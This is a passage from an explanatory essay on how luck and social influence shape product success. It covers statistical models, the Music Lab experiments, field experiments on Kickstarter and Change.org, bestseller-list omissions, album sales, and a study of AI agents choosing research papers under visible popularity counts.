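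A "hit" here is any product whose success is at least 3 standard deviations above average. If quality and success both follow bell curves and the R² between them is 0.4, a random hit is better than a random non-hit about 95 percent of the time. Yet a product whose quality is 3 standard deviations above average has only an 8 percent chance of becoming a hit.

### When the most successful products are not the best

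In the bell-curve model, more success always means higher expected quality. This may not hold if luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme luck is much more common than a bell curve allows. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which the strength of the snowball effect varies more than merit does. The most successful performers then tend to be those for whom this effect is strongest, and the "second best" have the highest expected merit.

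Suppose that success is quality plus luck, and that quality has a standard deviation of 1. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine products in ten and 3 for the tenth, which might be a song that can spread through short videos. An observer sees how successful each product is but not which group it belongs to.

| Success | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 |
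| 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 |

Expected quality rises with success until success reaches about 2.5, then drops sharply. Hardly any products in the calm group reach a success of 4, so one that does almost certainly belongs to the volatile group, where success is a weak indicator of quality.

Chart data fit this pattern. *A normative theory of luck* reports Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. After a Top 20 single, an act's next single typically reached only a position between 40 and 45. Acts whose singles had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next one. This is more striking because fame from a big hit should help the next single, but a follow-up's chart position still measures success, not quality.

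Earnings show a milder version of this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a study that linked Swedish men's scores on a military aptitude test to their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off and fell slightly at the very top. Top earners may still be better at their work, since job performance depends on more than cognitive ability.

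A long stay on a chart is not always better evidence of quality than a short one. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the average skill of those who survive repeated rounds of selection can rise at first and later fall when luck is heavy-tailed and carries over from one round to the next.

The 2012 model assumes that observers don't know how strong the snowball effect is for each product. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* (Denrell and Liu, 2021) examines markets where the effect is equally strong for all products. Customers choose between equally priced products based on quality and popularity. A poor product that gets lucky early on ends up with a medium market share, because its low quality limits its growth. A good product that is unlucky early on ends up with less than that, and only good products with early luck reach the top. Expected quality therefore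 rises with market share, dips in the middle and rises again.

They found such a dip in action and adventure films when they compared ticket sales with audience ratings on IMDb. Drama films, which open in far fewer cinemas, showed no dip. Ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, since people mostly rate films they chose to see.

The two models differ on whether the biggest hits are the best products on average. They are if the snowball effect is equally strong for every product, but they may not be if its strength varies in ways that nobody can see. A music chart seems closer to the second case, because one song may catch on in short videos while a similar one does not.

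### The number of attempts

Success is also weaker evidence of quality when many products compete. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by James March in which the winner among a great many competitors is likely to be the one whose performance varies most, whatever its average.

Suppose music generator A makes songs with an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Generator B's songs are worse on average, at −1, but more variable, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A random song from A is better than a random song from B 71 percent of the time. If each makes ten songs, A's best is typically a little better than B's, at 1.5 against 1.3. If each makes a thousand, B's best is typically better, at 3.9 against 3.2. Because a chart shows only the best songs, it would favour B in the second case, even though B is less reliable.

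The luck of the luckiest product grows with the number of attempts in the same way. It is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average among a thousand products and about 4.9 among a million. In the bell-curve model with R² at 0.4, a product of average quality with luck of 4.9 ends up 3.8 standard deviations above average in success, while a product with quality 3 standard deviations above average and average luck reaches only 1.9.

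If each attempt has a probability p of becoming a hit, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The calculation that gave a producer with 300 drafts a 95 percent chance of a usable song also applies to released songs. Suppose an observer hears that one of an AI system's songs has charted and wants to know whether the system's songs chart once in 1,000 releases or only once in 10,000.

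| Songs released | Chance of at least one hit if p = 1/1,000 | Chance if p = 1/10,000 | How strongly a hit favours the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 to 1 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 |

A hit among 100 releases is strong evidence that the songs came from the better system, but after 100,000 releases, the news that some song has charted doesn't help tell the systems apart, because either one would have had a hit by then. The number of hits would still distinguish them, since the better system would have about 100 and the other about 10. Judging quality therefore requires the hit rate, the number of hits divided by the number of releases, and people who upload AI-made songs in bulk rarely publish how many they have released.

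Research on careers in other fields suggests that, up to a point, it is reasonable to treat each work's success as a separate random draw. Ibrahim and Zaki found that a programmer's most successful package was almost equally likely to be any of their packages, though slightly more likely to be an early one. Earlier researchers had found the same for scientific papers, films, music and books. People who produce more therefore have more chances of a big hit. But one success also improves the chances of the next for a while, so three hits in a row from the same person are weaker evidence of quality than three independent ones.

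### Success and failure as evidence

A hit is usually stronger evidence about quality than a failure, because hits are rare. Suppose one product in 20 is outstanding, with quality 3 standard deviations above average, and the rest are exactly average. If R² is 0.1, an outstanding product has a 1.5 percent chance of becoming a hit and an average one has a 0.08 percent chance. When a product becomes a hit, the probability that it is outstanding rises from 5 percent to about 51 percent. When it fails, the probability falls only to 4.9 percent, because nearly all outstanding products fail too.

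Bakshy and colleagues found that the largest cascades on Twitter usually started with people who had many followers and past successes, but most people with those advantages never started a large one. They concluded that such attributes were probably necessary for success but "far from sufficient".

The asymmetry depends partly on how people record success. In the bell-curve model, a product 3 standard deviations below average is as informative as one 3 above. Real markets rarely separate failures this finely. Fewer than 3 percent of the 2015 Twitter cascades reached ten retweeters, and 63 percent of the packages that Ibrahim and Zaki studied had no other package depending on them after five years. A music chart lists the top songs but not the order of the rest.

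How much a hit reveals about quality also depends on how rarely average products become hits without luck. In the example with R² at 0.1, suppose heavy promotion adds one standard deviation to an average product's success. The product's chance of a hit then rises to about 1.7 percent, slightly more than that of an outstanding product without promotion. An observer who does not know which products were promoted can learn very little from a hit.

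Finally, the asymmetry reverses when there are many attempts. A system whose songs chart once in 10,000 releases has a 99 percent chance of having no hits in 100 releases, so that failure reveals almost nothing. Its chance of having no hits in 100,000 releases is only about 1 in 22,000. After that many releases, a single hit reveals almost nothing about the system, but having no hits would be strong evidence that its songs chart less often than once in 10,000 releases.

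## Experiments that run the same market several times

Forecasting studies cannot separate luck from factors that researchers failed to measure. Estimating luck directly would require releasing the same product into the same market several times and comparing the results. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, illustrate the difficulty with the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected before it sold millions of copies. The publishers may have misjudged a book that was certain to succeed, or the book may have been lucky. Sales figures, however detailed, cannot distinguish between these explanations because they record only one history. If someone could rerun history from the day of publication, success every time would be due to the book's own features, while success in only some reruns would be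 partly due to chance.

Researchers with a website and enough visitors can run the same market several times using songs that nobody knows, though nobody can release Harry Potter a second time.

### The Music Lab

Between October 2004 and March 2005, Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,341 participants, most of them young Americans. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by obscure bands. Visitors could play a song, give it one to five stars and then download it for free.

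In each experiment, the site assigned every visitor at random to one of nine groups. An independent group of about 1,440 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, called "worlds", had about 700 people each, who also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of audience. If their hits differed by more than those of random groups that size normally would, the cause had to be how people reacted to earlier choices.

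The design works only if the songs are new to everyone. Salganik and colleagues drew the bands at random from about 1,000 paying members of a music-hosting site and dropped those that had toured widely. Two experts in popular music recognised none of the songs. Participants' own reports were less useful, since 14 percent said they had heard of a band the researchers had invented.

The two experiments differed in how prominently the page displayed popularity. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, as on a music chart. Ranking the songs strongly affected what people played. The most popular song at any moment had about a 20 percent chance of being played by the next visitor in the first experiment and almost a 50 percent chance in the second.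 A song of middling popularity had about a 7 percent chance in the first and 5 percent in the second.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has them all. The average share is 1/48, or 2.1 percent. A Gini coefficient of 0.5 means that the shares of two songs picked at random differ by 2.1 percentage points on average, which equals the average share.

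To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's market share across the eight worlds. They took the difference between the two shares for each of the 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged these differences over all pairs and all 48 songs. To estimate how much two groups would differ without any influence, they split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

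In the table below, the ranges of the Gini coefficient come from Salganik and Watts, and the approximate values for unpredictability come from Borghesi and Bouchaud's *Of Songs and Men*. Ormerod and Glass (2009) calculated the winning song's share in every world in *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*.

| | No counts shown | Counts shown, random order | Counts shown, ranked by downloads |
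|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | about 0.2 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Average difference in a song's share between two worlds | 0.45 points | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Winning song's share of downloads | 4 to 5% | 5 to 10% | 13 to 19% |

A difference of 1.3 points is large when the average song has only 2.1 percent of the market. It means that about 31 percent of the downloads in one ranked world would have to move to different songs to match another ranked world (1.3 points times 48 songs, halved because each download that one song loses goes to another). The figure is 19 percent for the worlds with unranked counts. It is 11 percent for random halves of the independent group, which is the ordinary sampling error in groups of this size.

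Every ranked world was more unequal than every unranked world. Ranking also raised unpredictability by about 50 percent, but this result is less certain (p ≈ 0.06). The two experiments ran one after the other with somewhat different audiences, as women made up 36 percent of the first and 74 percent of the second. The comparison between experiments is therefore weaker than the comparisons within each one, where random assignment kept the groups alike.

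Songs that did well in the independent group did better on average in the other worlds, but a song of any given quality could have a wide range of results. The best songs rarely did badly, the worst rarely did well, and the ranks of middling songs were the hardest to predict. The top of the ranking varied less between worlds. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) found that one song was the most popular in all but one of the ranked worlds.

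Ormerod and Glass found that in four of the eight ranked worlds, the song that led after the first 4 or 5 percent of downloads went on to win, although it had only 7 to 13 downloads at that point. In the two independent groups, the early leader did not win. Social influence therefore makes the final ranking harder to predict before release but easier to predict soon afterwards.

Salganik and Watts note that download counts in these experiments give each listener useful information, because popular songs do tend to be better. But the more listeners use the counts, the less the final counts reflect what listeners like.

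### How the experiments measure appeal

Comparing success with quality requires a measure of quality that popularity has not affected. Salganik and Watts use a song's *appeal*, its share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody could see anyone else's choices. They avoid the word "quality" because popularity among people who choose alone may not be the same as quality.

Appeal combines two decisions, because a visitor first chose a song to play, knowing only the names of the band and the song, and then decided whether to download it. A band with an intriguing name could therefore gain appeal before anyone had heard its music. The share of plays that lead to a download, which Salganik and Watts call the "batting average", better reflects what visitors thought of the music itself. It agreed well with the star ratings, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment.

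Appeal also depends on the audience. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who had taken part in an unrelated study and were older, more often male and more international. They played about twice as many songs as participants in the second experiment but downloaded only 17 percent of what they played, compared with 40 percent. The correlation between a song's appeal to the two audiences was only 0.37. Some of the mismatch must be sampling error, because the average song had only about 35 downloads in the new independent group, but the tastes clearly differed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with the younger audience. With the new audience, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other.

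In the third experiment, inequality in the new worlds was about the same as before, but different songs were the most popular. A chart can show at most what appeals to the people who use it, so a hit with one country's teenagers is weak evidence of what listeners in general like.

### Swapping the counts

In the first three experiments, any misleading popularity arose by accident. Salganik and Watts created it deliberately in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. After a normal start, they reversed the popularity ranking in two worlds and left a third alone. The most popular song swapped download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. One song with 128 downloads now showed 9. Because the page ranked songs by their counts, the former leaders also dropped to the bottom of the list.

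The best song climbed back towards the top, but the second-best did not recover in time. It was on course to finish 5th in the untouched world but 20th and 23rd in the inverted ones. The rank correlation between a song's final position and its appeal was 0.82 in the untouched world, and 0.40 and 0.45 in the inverted ones. By the formula for comparing two random products, the more successful of two songs would also be the more appealing one about 81 percent of the time in the untouched world, but only about 64 percent in the inverted ones.

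The false counts also reduced total downloads by about a quarter, with 2,898 songs downloaded in the untouched world and only 2,197 and 2,160 in the inverted ones. This is probably because the counts led people to play songs they did not like enough to keep. Total sales might therefore carry information that rankings lack, since a market that promotes the wrong products can sell less overall. But in practice nobody would notice the shortfall without an untouched market for comparison.

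### Do better products catch up?

Van de Rijt argues that such distortions usually correct themselves. He could check what happened during the experiments because Salganik's project page, *musiclab*, links to the anonymised data from all of them.

His argument starts from the premise that a worse product can stay ahead only if new customers choose it at least as often as past customers did. Suppose only 15 percent of people would choose product A over product B on their own, but 95 percent of the first customers happen to choose A. If the next customers give equal weight to their own tastes and the crowd's choices, 55 percent of them choose A. When that second group is as large as the first, A's overall share drops to 75 percent. The next group chooses A even less often, and B eventually takes the lead. The worse product can stay ahead only if customers follow the crowd much more closely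 than this.

In the inversion experiment, 20 of the 24 swaps put a less appealing song ahead of a more appealing one, and the less appealing song's advantage shrank in all 20 pairs. The best song was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, but among the second half of participants it still drew more downloads than the song it had swapped places with, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

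Van de Rijt also divided the downloads in each original Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half. In the first experiment, the average rank correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half. Random samples of the same size from the independent group, where people could not copy anyone, reached 0.79, so the distortion had almost disappeared. In the second experiment, where the page ranked the songs, the average correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the random samples, and it fell in one of the eight worlds. Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to complete, which is more accurate for the first experiment than for the second.

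People also copy less than the theory of information cascades predicts. Van de Rijt reanalysed a laboratory game in which players guessed which of two urns a ball came from after seeing all the earlier guesses. When about 90 percent of earlier players had chosen the wrong urn, 77 percent of the next players also chose it. When 64 percent had chosen it, 57 percent of the next players did. Players trusted their own evidence more than a perfectly rational player would have, which kept the cascades from lasting.

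None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran a longer one online. Participants made seven choices between two options, including pictures, song fragments and ideas for green technology. He picked options that were hard to choose between, so that social influence could have as much effect as possible, and made the less appealing option look popular. In every trial, the more appealing option eventually gained a stable majority.

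Borghesi and Bouchaud's model is one way to reconcile the two sets of results. In their model, people weigh a song's general attractiveness, their own taste and the song's popularity. If the weight on popularity is below a critical value, the differences between worlds disappear as the audience grows, but above it some differences remain however many people take part. When they fitted the model to the Music Lab data, the weight was 0.17 in the unranked experiment, well below the critical value of about 0.29, and 0.30 in the ranked one, almost exactly at the critical value. The model therefore predicts that a larger audience would have removed most of the luck from the unranked market but might not have done so in the ranked one. The fit is rough, because the model treats playing and downloading a song as a single decision.

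Even if better products eventually win, observers may have to judge them before that happens. The inversion experiment ended with good songs still far below their natural positions, while charts come out every week. New downloads are a better guide to quality than total downloads, which still include the effects of early luck. A product is gaining market share if its share of new customers is higher than its share of all past customers, and in a market like van de Rijt's that is a sign of quality.

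### How many options people can try

Van de Rijt's longest experiment offered two options at a time, and everyone could examine both. The Music Lab offered 48 songs, and half of the visitors in each of the first two experiments played no more than one. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that this difference matters because popularity influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

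A made-up example shows how much the first step, choosing which song to play, can matter. Suppose that 40 percent of the people who play song A download it, compared with 20 percent for song B. B is at the top of the list, where 50 percent of visitors play it, and A is in the middle, where 5 percent do. Among 700 visitors, B gets 70 downloads and A gets 14, so the worse song is five times as successful even though nobody has misjudged either one. The download counts act as a form of distribution here, affecting success by affecting which songs people hear.

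One attempt to reproduce the Music Lab's results failed, possibly because it used only ten songs. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, describe this laboratory experiment by Antenore and colleagues, which found no effect of social influence. They argue that participants had time to play every song and so did not need the counts. The third Music Lab experiment is consistent with this explanation. Its visitors played twice as many songs as those in the second, and the differences between worlds appeared to be smaller.

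In a ranked list, the most popular song has both the highest count and the best position. Epstein and colleagues cite work by Hogg and Lerman in which position had twice the effect of the popularity signal. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, concluded from another experiment that social influence does not inevitably make markets unpredictable, and that the effect depends on how the site uses it. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) makes the same argument with a model much like that of the trial-offer shops described earlier, in which the best products reliably win if the site lists them by quality. However, a real platform rarely knows the quality of a new product, and it may prefer to promote whatever earns it the most.

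Epstein and colleagues tested whether the Music Lab's findings hold for images, using AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals that nobody had seen before. Their website assigned 549 voters to 16 worlds. Half of the worlds displayed vote counts and enlarged the popular images, and half did not. Each condition came in two layouts, a ranked list and a cloud that showed all the animals at once. Showing popularity raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.08, from about 0.62, and made the worlds differ more from one another. Several of the worlds with visible votes came to favour strange underwater creatures without eyes or heads, while the other worlds mostly preferred animals with familiar faces.

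This evidence is weaker than the Music Lab's. Each world had only about 34 voters on average. Epstein and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants, but they stopped early because too few people came, and they changed how they measured unpredictability. The result supports the original finding but would be weak evidence on its own.

### When participants make the products

The Music Lab's songs existed before anyone voted on them, so popularity could affect their success but not their quality. In real markets, songwriters and software companies can see what is selling before they make the next product. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that includes this feedback.

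The researchers recruited 1,008 people online to draw black-and-white images on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels. They ran 128 markets, each starting with one image. Participants entered a market one at a time, looked at up to 12 of its most recent images, chose one and changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels. The new image then joined the market for the next participant to see. Each market ran for 60 rounds, so the experiment produced 7,680 images. The researchers told participants to make an image that later participants would choose. In half of the markets, participants could also see how many times earlier participants had chosen each image. Each of these markets was paired with one that started from the same image but showed no counts. Separate groups of people rated the images and classified the changes.

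The images' success was more unequal in markets with counts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61 in markets without them. Markets with counts also had more similar images and took longer to move away from their starting image. The researchers estimated that people judged the images on their merits about as often in both conditions, and that the counts mostly led people who might otherwise have picked at random to follow the crowd.

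Participants who saw the counts also changed fewer pixels. Their odds of turning an image into something fundamentally different were 16 percent lower, and their odds of extending an existing pattern were 18 percent higher. During the first 48 rounds, raters found the images from markets with counts less beautiful and less creative. In the last 12 rounds the gap narrowed and may have reversed, but the reversal was not statistically significant (p = 0.14 for beauty).

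Gautheron and colleagues suggest that a late reversal occurs because cautious editing slows progress while an image is poor and most changes would improve it, but protects the image once it is good and most changes would make it worse. They have not yet established whether the counts made people more cautious directly or by steering them to images that invited smaller changes.

In a market like this, success and quality affect each other. If songwriters copy the current hits, a chart full of similar songs reflects what they thought would sell, and it may be poor evidence of what they or their tools could have made. Epstein and colleagues found the opposite effect on variety, with more diverse animals in the worlds that showed votes. The difference may arise because their visitors mainly voted on computer-generated animals, whereas Gautheron's participants had to build on the images they chose.

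### AI agents as the audience

AI systems now choose products as well as make them. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) repeated the Music Lab with 1,000 AI agents, each a fresh run of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol with no memory of the others. Chupilkin replaced the songs with all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent read the titles and abstracts in random order and chose any number of papers to read in full. Chupilkin divided the agents into ten communities of 100, and the agents in each community chose one after another. In five communities, the agents could see how many earlier agents had selected each paper.

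Agents who saw the counts chose fewer papers (14.3 on average, compared with 17.3), and their choices were more concentrated (a Gini coefficient of 0.844, compared with 0.753). The five communities with counts chose 73 different papers between them, and the five without counts chose 90. But the papers' overall order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.953 between their total selections in the two conditions. The counts mainly made the agents' shared favourites more dominant.

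That correlation pools five communities on each side, so differences between single communities largely cancel out. On the measure used above for the Music Lab, about 11 percent of the selections in one community with counts would have to move to match another, compared with 7 percent for communities without counts. The gap is partly due to agents who saw counts making fewer selections, since smaller totals are noisier. When Chupilkin adjusted for this, the figures were 10.7 and 8.7 percent. In the unranked Music Lab worlds, the figure for human listeners was about 19 percent. The agent communities may differ less because copies of a single model have nearly the same taste.

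A second experiment tested whether a random head start could change the agents' choices. Chupilkin took 20 papers of intermediate popularity and created 20 new communities of ten agents, arranged in pairs. In one community of each pair, ten papers began with five false selections and the other ten with none. In the other community, the two sets were swapped. Each paper therefore appeared both with and without a head start, so any difference had to come from the false selections. Later agents selected a paper 60 percent of the time when it had the head start and 14.45 percent of the time when it did not.

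Van de Rijt's test had only ten agents in each community, too few to show whether such an advantage would last. A lead of five to zero made later agents favour the boosted papers by about four to one, which is less lopsided than the starting position, so the lead might eventually shrink. However, the gap in selection rates was slightly larger among the last five agents in each community (47.7 points) than among the first five (43.4 points). The boost was also unusually conspicuous, because every other paper started at zero.

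The papers that agents chose most often were not especially popular with human economists. The rank correlation between how often agents chose a paper and how often it was cited was 0.29 when the agents saw no counts and 0.24 when they did, and the correlation with downloads was close to zero. Citations and downloads are imperfect measures of quality, and the papers were less than two years old. Even so, the results suggest that where AI agents choose software or sources for people, usage figures partly reflect one model's preferences and its response to visible popularity.

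### From the laboratory to real markets

The Music Lab probably understates social influence in some ways. Salganik and colleagues expect it to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing, critics and media attention add to it. Their participants could take part only once and could not share opinions on the site. Any who secretly discussed the songs would have made the worlds more alike, so the measured unpredictability is a lower bound. The researchers also expect that a longer list of songs would make results more unequal and more unpredictable, while songs closer in quality would make them less unequal but more unpredictable. A real music service offers millions of songs, and many of its new releases are probably close in quality.

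Other features of the experiments may exaggerate the role of luck. The worlds with visible counts recorded only 659 to 1,149 downloads each, or roughly 14 to 24 per song, so a handful of people could change a song's rank. Participants chose between bands they had never heard of, while many real customers know an artist's earlier work or have already used a company's products. Participants also risked nothing by downloading a bad song. A firm that pays for software every month has a stronger reason to test it and cancel if it disappoints, which should make quality matter more.

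Van de Rijt's finding that better products catch up also has limits. He says it applies when people can easily find the unpopular option and when popularity doesn't make a product more useful. Limited shelf space, unequal media coverage and network effects can break these conditions. A rival to a preinstalled app may be better, but it can't catch up if customers never try it.

These experiments show that luck can matter a great deal, but they don't measure how much it matters in any particular real market. Salganik and Watts suspect that a product's average success over thousands of parallel worlds would closely follow its appeal. They consider it an open question how much of its success in the one world we can observe is signal and how much is noise.

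## Experiments and accidents in real markets

In a live market, researchers can pick some products at random and give them a small, unearned boost in popularity. They can't release the same song into eight parallel copies of a real chart, as the Music Lab did on its own website, but the chosen products are as good as the rest on average, so any later gap in success must come from the boost. Similar differences sometimes arise by accident, as when a newspaper mistakenly leaves a book off its bestseller list.

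### Gifts of popularity

In an early experiment, Hanson and Putler (1996), in *Hits and misses*, inflated the download counts shown beside software on an online service, and users then downloaded those programs more often. *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* found a similar pattern in observational data. Downloads jumped or dropped when a program's download rank changed, and user reviews had no effect on adoption of the most popular program. The observational evidence is weaker because good publicity could have raised both a program's rank and its later downloads.

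*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a much larger experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down, as they do on Reddit. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, it covered 101,281 comments over five months. A random few received one false positive vote as soon as they appeared, others received one false negative vote, and the rest received neither.

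A single fake positive vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25 percent, so the effect lasted as long as people were voting on the comment. It arose because some readers changed their opinion and because more readers voted, on a site where most votes were positive anyway. The size of the effect varied with the topic and with whether the opinions came from readers' friends or enemies.

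False negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other readers voted the comments back up. Herding on this site therefore pushed scores only upward. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, calls this path dependence in ratings, meaning that a comment's final score depends partly on who happened to vote first.

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published experiments on four platforms, on some of which people had more at stake than when voting on comments. According to Healy's *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014), they wanted to separate luck and bandwagons from quality that only becomes visible over time. They gave money to new projects on Kickstarter, favourable ratings to product reviews on Epinions, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to petitions on Change.org. Quartz's *To jumpstart your favorite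 cause help early* reports samples of nearly 300 Kickstarter campaigns, close to 500 reviews, about 520 editors with similar rates of editing, and 200 petitions.

The researchers donated to 100 of 200 Kickstarter projects that had no funding yet. The press release *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success* reports that 70 percent of these projects went on to attract other donors, compared with 39 percent of the projects left alone. (The State University of New York gives 35 percent for the second group.) By the press release's figures, about 31 of every 100 projects found another donor only because of the gift, 39 would have found one anyway, and 30 found none even with the gift.

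Larger gifts added little further success, and the 2014 paper reports diminishing returns more generally. Feedback on these platforms was therefore weaker than proportional, and in the urn models feedback that weak lets the better product end up ahead. One plausible reason for the diminishing returns is that a first donation removes much of the suspicion that nobody wants the project, so a second has less left to remove.

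### Sixty signatures for a petition

The petition experiment gave the least certain result of the four. The researchers added 12 signatures to 100 of the 200 petitions, chosen at random. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures and the others 1.74, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). By then the petitions had almost stopped gaining signatures, so waiting longer would not have helped.

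van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore ran a larger version. They wrote 400 petitions of their own about economic inequality, one for every combination of 50 American states, four tax proposals and two styles of argument. They launched four a day for 100 days. Sixty students and academics who agreed with the petitions lent their names, so that each petition began with 5, 23, 41 or 59 real signatures. Even 59 was too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions. Any effect therefore had to come from visitors seeing the number, with no help from extra exposure.

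Most of the later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one person who signed 321 of them. The researchers assumed that such people did not weigh each petition separately, so they also counted separately the people who signed only one. The 100 petitions that began with 5 signatures attracted 47 of these one-time signers, and the 100 that began with 59 attracted 81, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). Among all signers, the difference was proportionally much smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.36).

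The researchers consider the effect very small, even though an increase from 47 to 81 is 72 percent. About 150 initial signatures were needed to produce one more. Adding 1,000 signatures would attract about 6 more signers, who would in turn attract almost nobody. What a petition asked for mattered as much as its early support. A proposed tax on millionaires attracted 0.37 more one-time signers per petition than a higher capital gains tax did, about the same effect as 60 extra initial signatures.

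The petitions attracted few visitors, and each signature would presumably influence more people on a busier page. Van de Rijt and his co-authors also expect a stronger effect when the earlier signatories are friends or when supporters pass the petition on to others, both of which their experiment excluded.

Seeing what is popular can also change how customers divide their attention between established businesses. *Long Tail or Steep Tail* describes a field experiment with a website that lists wedding services. When customers could easily see how often others had clicked on each business, the most popular businesses became even more popular.

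### Books left off a bestseller list

In *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety* (2006), Alan Sorensen used mistakes in the New York Times bestseller list to measure how the list affects a book's sales. The newspaper surveyed nearly 4,000 bookshops each week and estimated national sales from their answers. Sorensen had more complete sales records, taken from shop tills, for over 1,200 hardcover novels released in 2001 and 2002. He found 182 occasions when a novel had sold enough to make the list of 15 but was missing from it.

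Most of these novels should have appeared near the bottom of the list, so Sorensen compared the 75 that belonged at number 13, 14 or 15 with 44 novels that did first appear there. The two groups had similar prices and a similar mix of genres, which suggests that the omissions were accidents rather than editorial choices.

Sales of a new novel normally fall from week to week. In the week in question, sales of the omitted novels fell by 22.7 percent and sales of the listed ones by 7.6 percent. The listed novels thus sold about 19 percent more than they otherwise would have. This estimate is imprecise (p = 0.084, even on a one-sided test), partly because sales of the listed novels varied more than four times as much as those of the omitted ones.

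Sorensen also followed 799 novels over time, comparing each one's sales after it reached the list with its own earlier trend. The list reflects sales from three weeks before, so every book has a sales record before it first appears. The weekly change in sales was 8.7 percentage points higher in a book's first week on the list. In later weeks the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and dropping off the list had little effect.

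This timing suggests that the gains came more from news of a book's popularity than from promotion. Bookshops discount and display bestsellers for as long as they remain on the list, so a promotional effect should have lasted for weeks, whereas a book's popularity is news only when it first makes the list. Established authors also gained nothing, presumably because readers already expect John Grisham's latest novel to be on the list. The gains were largest for eleven first-time novelists, whose first-week improvement averaged 35 percentage points.

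Sorensen converts these figures into yearly sales and reports increases of 13.7 percent for a typical book and 57 percent for a first novel. But his formula divides the extra copies by first-week sales instead of sales over the whole year. If a novel sells 10,000 copies in its first week and its sales then fall 30 percent each week, as he assumes, it sells about 33,300 copies in a year. If it appears on the list in its fourth week and gains 35 points, it sells about 5,700 more, which is 57 percent of its first-week sales but 17 percent of its yearly sales. The same calculation gives about 4 percent for a typical book.

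Neither figure could explain why book sales are so unequal. The 12 most successful of 1,217 novels took a quarter of all sales in their first six months. Some forms of publicity raised sales far more than the list did. The estimates imply that a novel sold roughly seven times as many copies in the week Oprah Winfrey's television book club announced it as its next choice as it had the week before.

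### What a new album does for an old one

An album's quality does not change when the artist releases another one. Hendricks and Sorensen (2009) used this fact in *Information and the Skewness of Music Sales* to estimate how many sales an album loses because people have never heard of it. They collected weekly sales of 888 albums by 355 artists who debuted between 1993 and 2002, when most people discovered music through the radio.

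Ken Hendricks and Alan Sorensen compared the older albums of artists who had just released a new one with albums of the same age by artists who had not yet done so. This assumes that the timing of a release is unrelated to how the older album is selling. They found that neither an album's success nor how fast its sales declined predicted when the next one would come out.

A second album raised weekly sales of the first by 40 to 55 percent. The increase began about a month before the release, when radio stations started playing the new songs, and lasted at least six months after it. If the new album had only led people to buy the old one sooner than they would have anyway, later sales would have fallen below their normal level, but they did not.

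The increase depended on how successful the new album was. If an artist's first album had sold fewer than 250,000 copies in its first year and the second sold more than that, sales of the first rose by 149 percent over the 39 weeks around the second's release. If only the first had passed 250,000, its sales rose by 7 percent. The increase was also 10 to 14 percentage points smaller in the artist's home city, where more people already knew the music.

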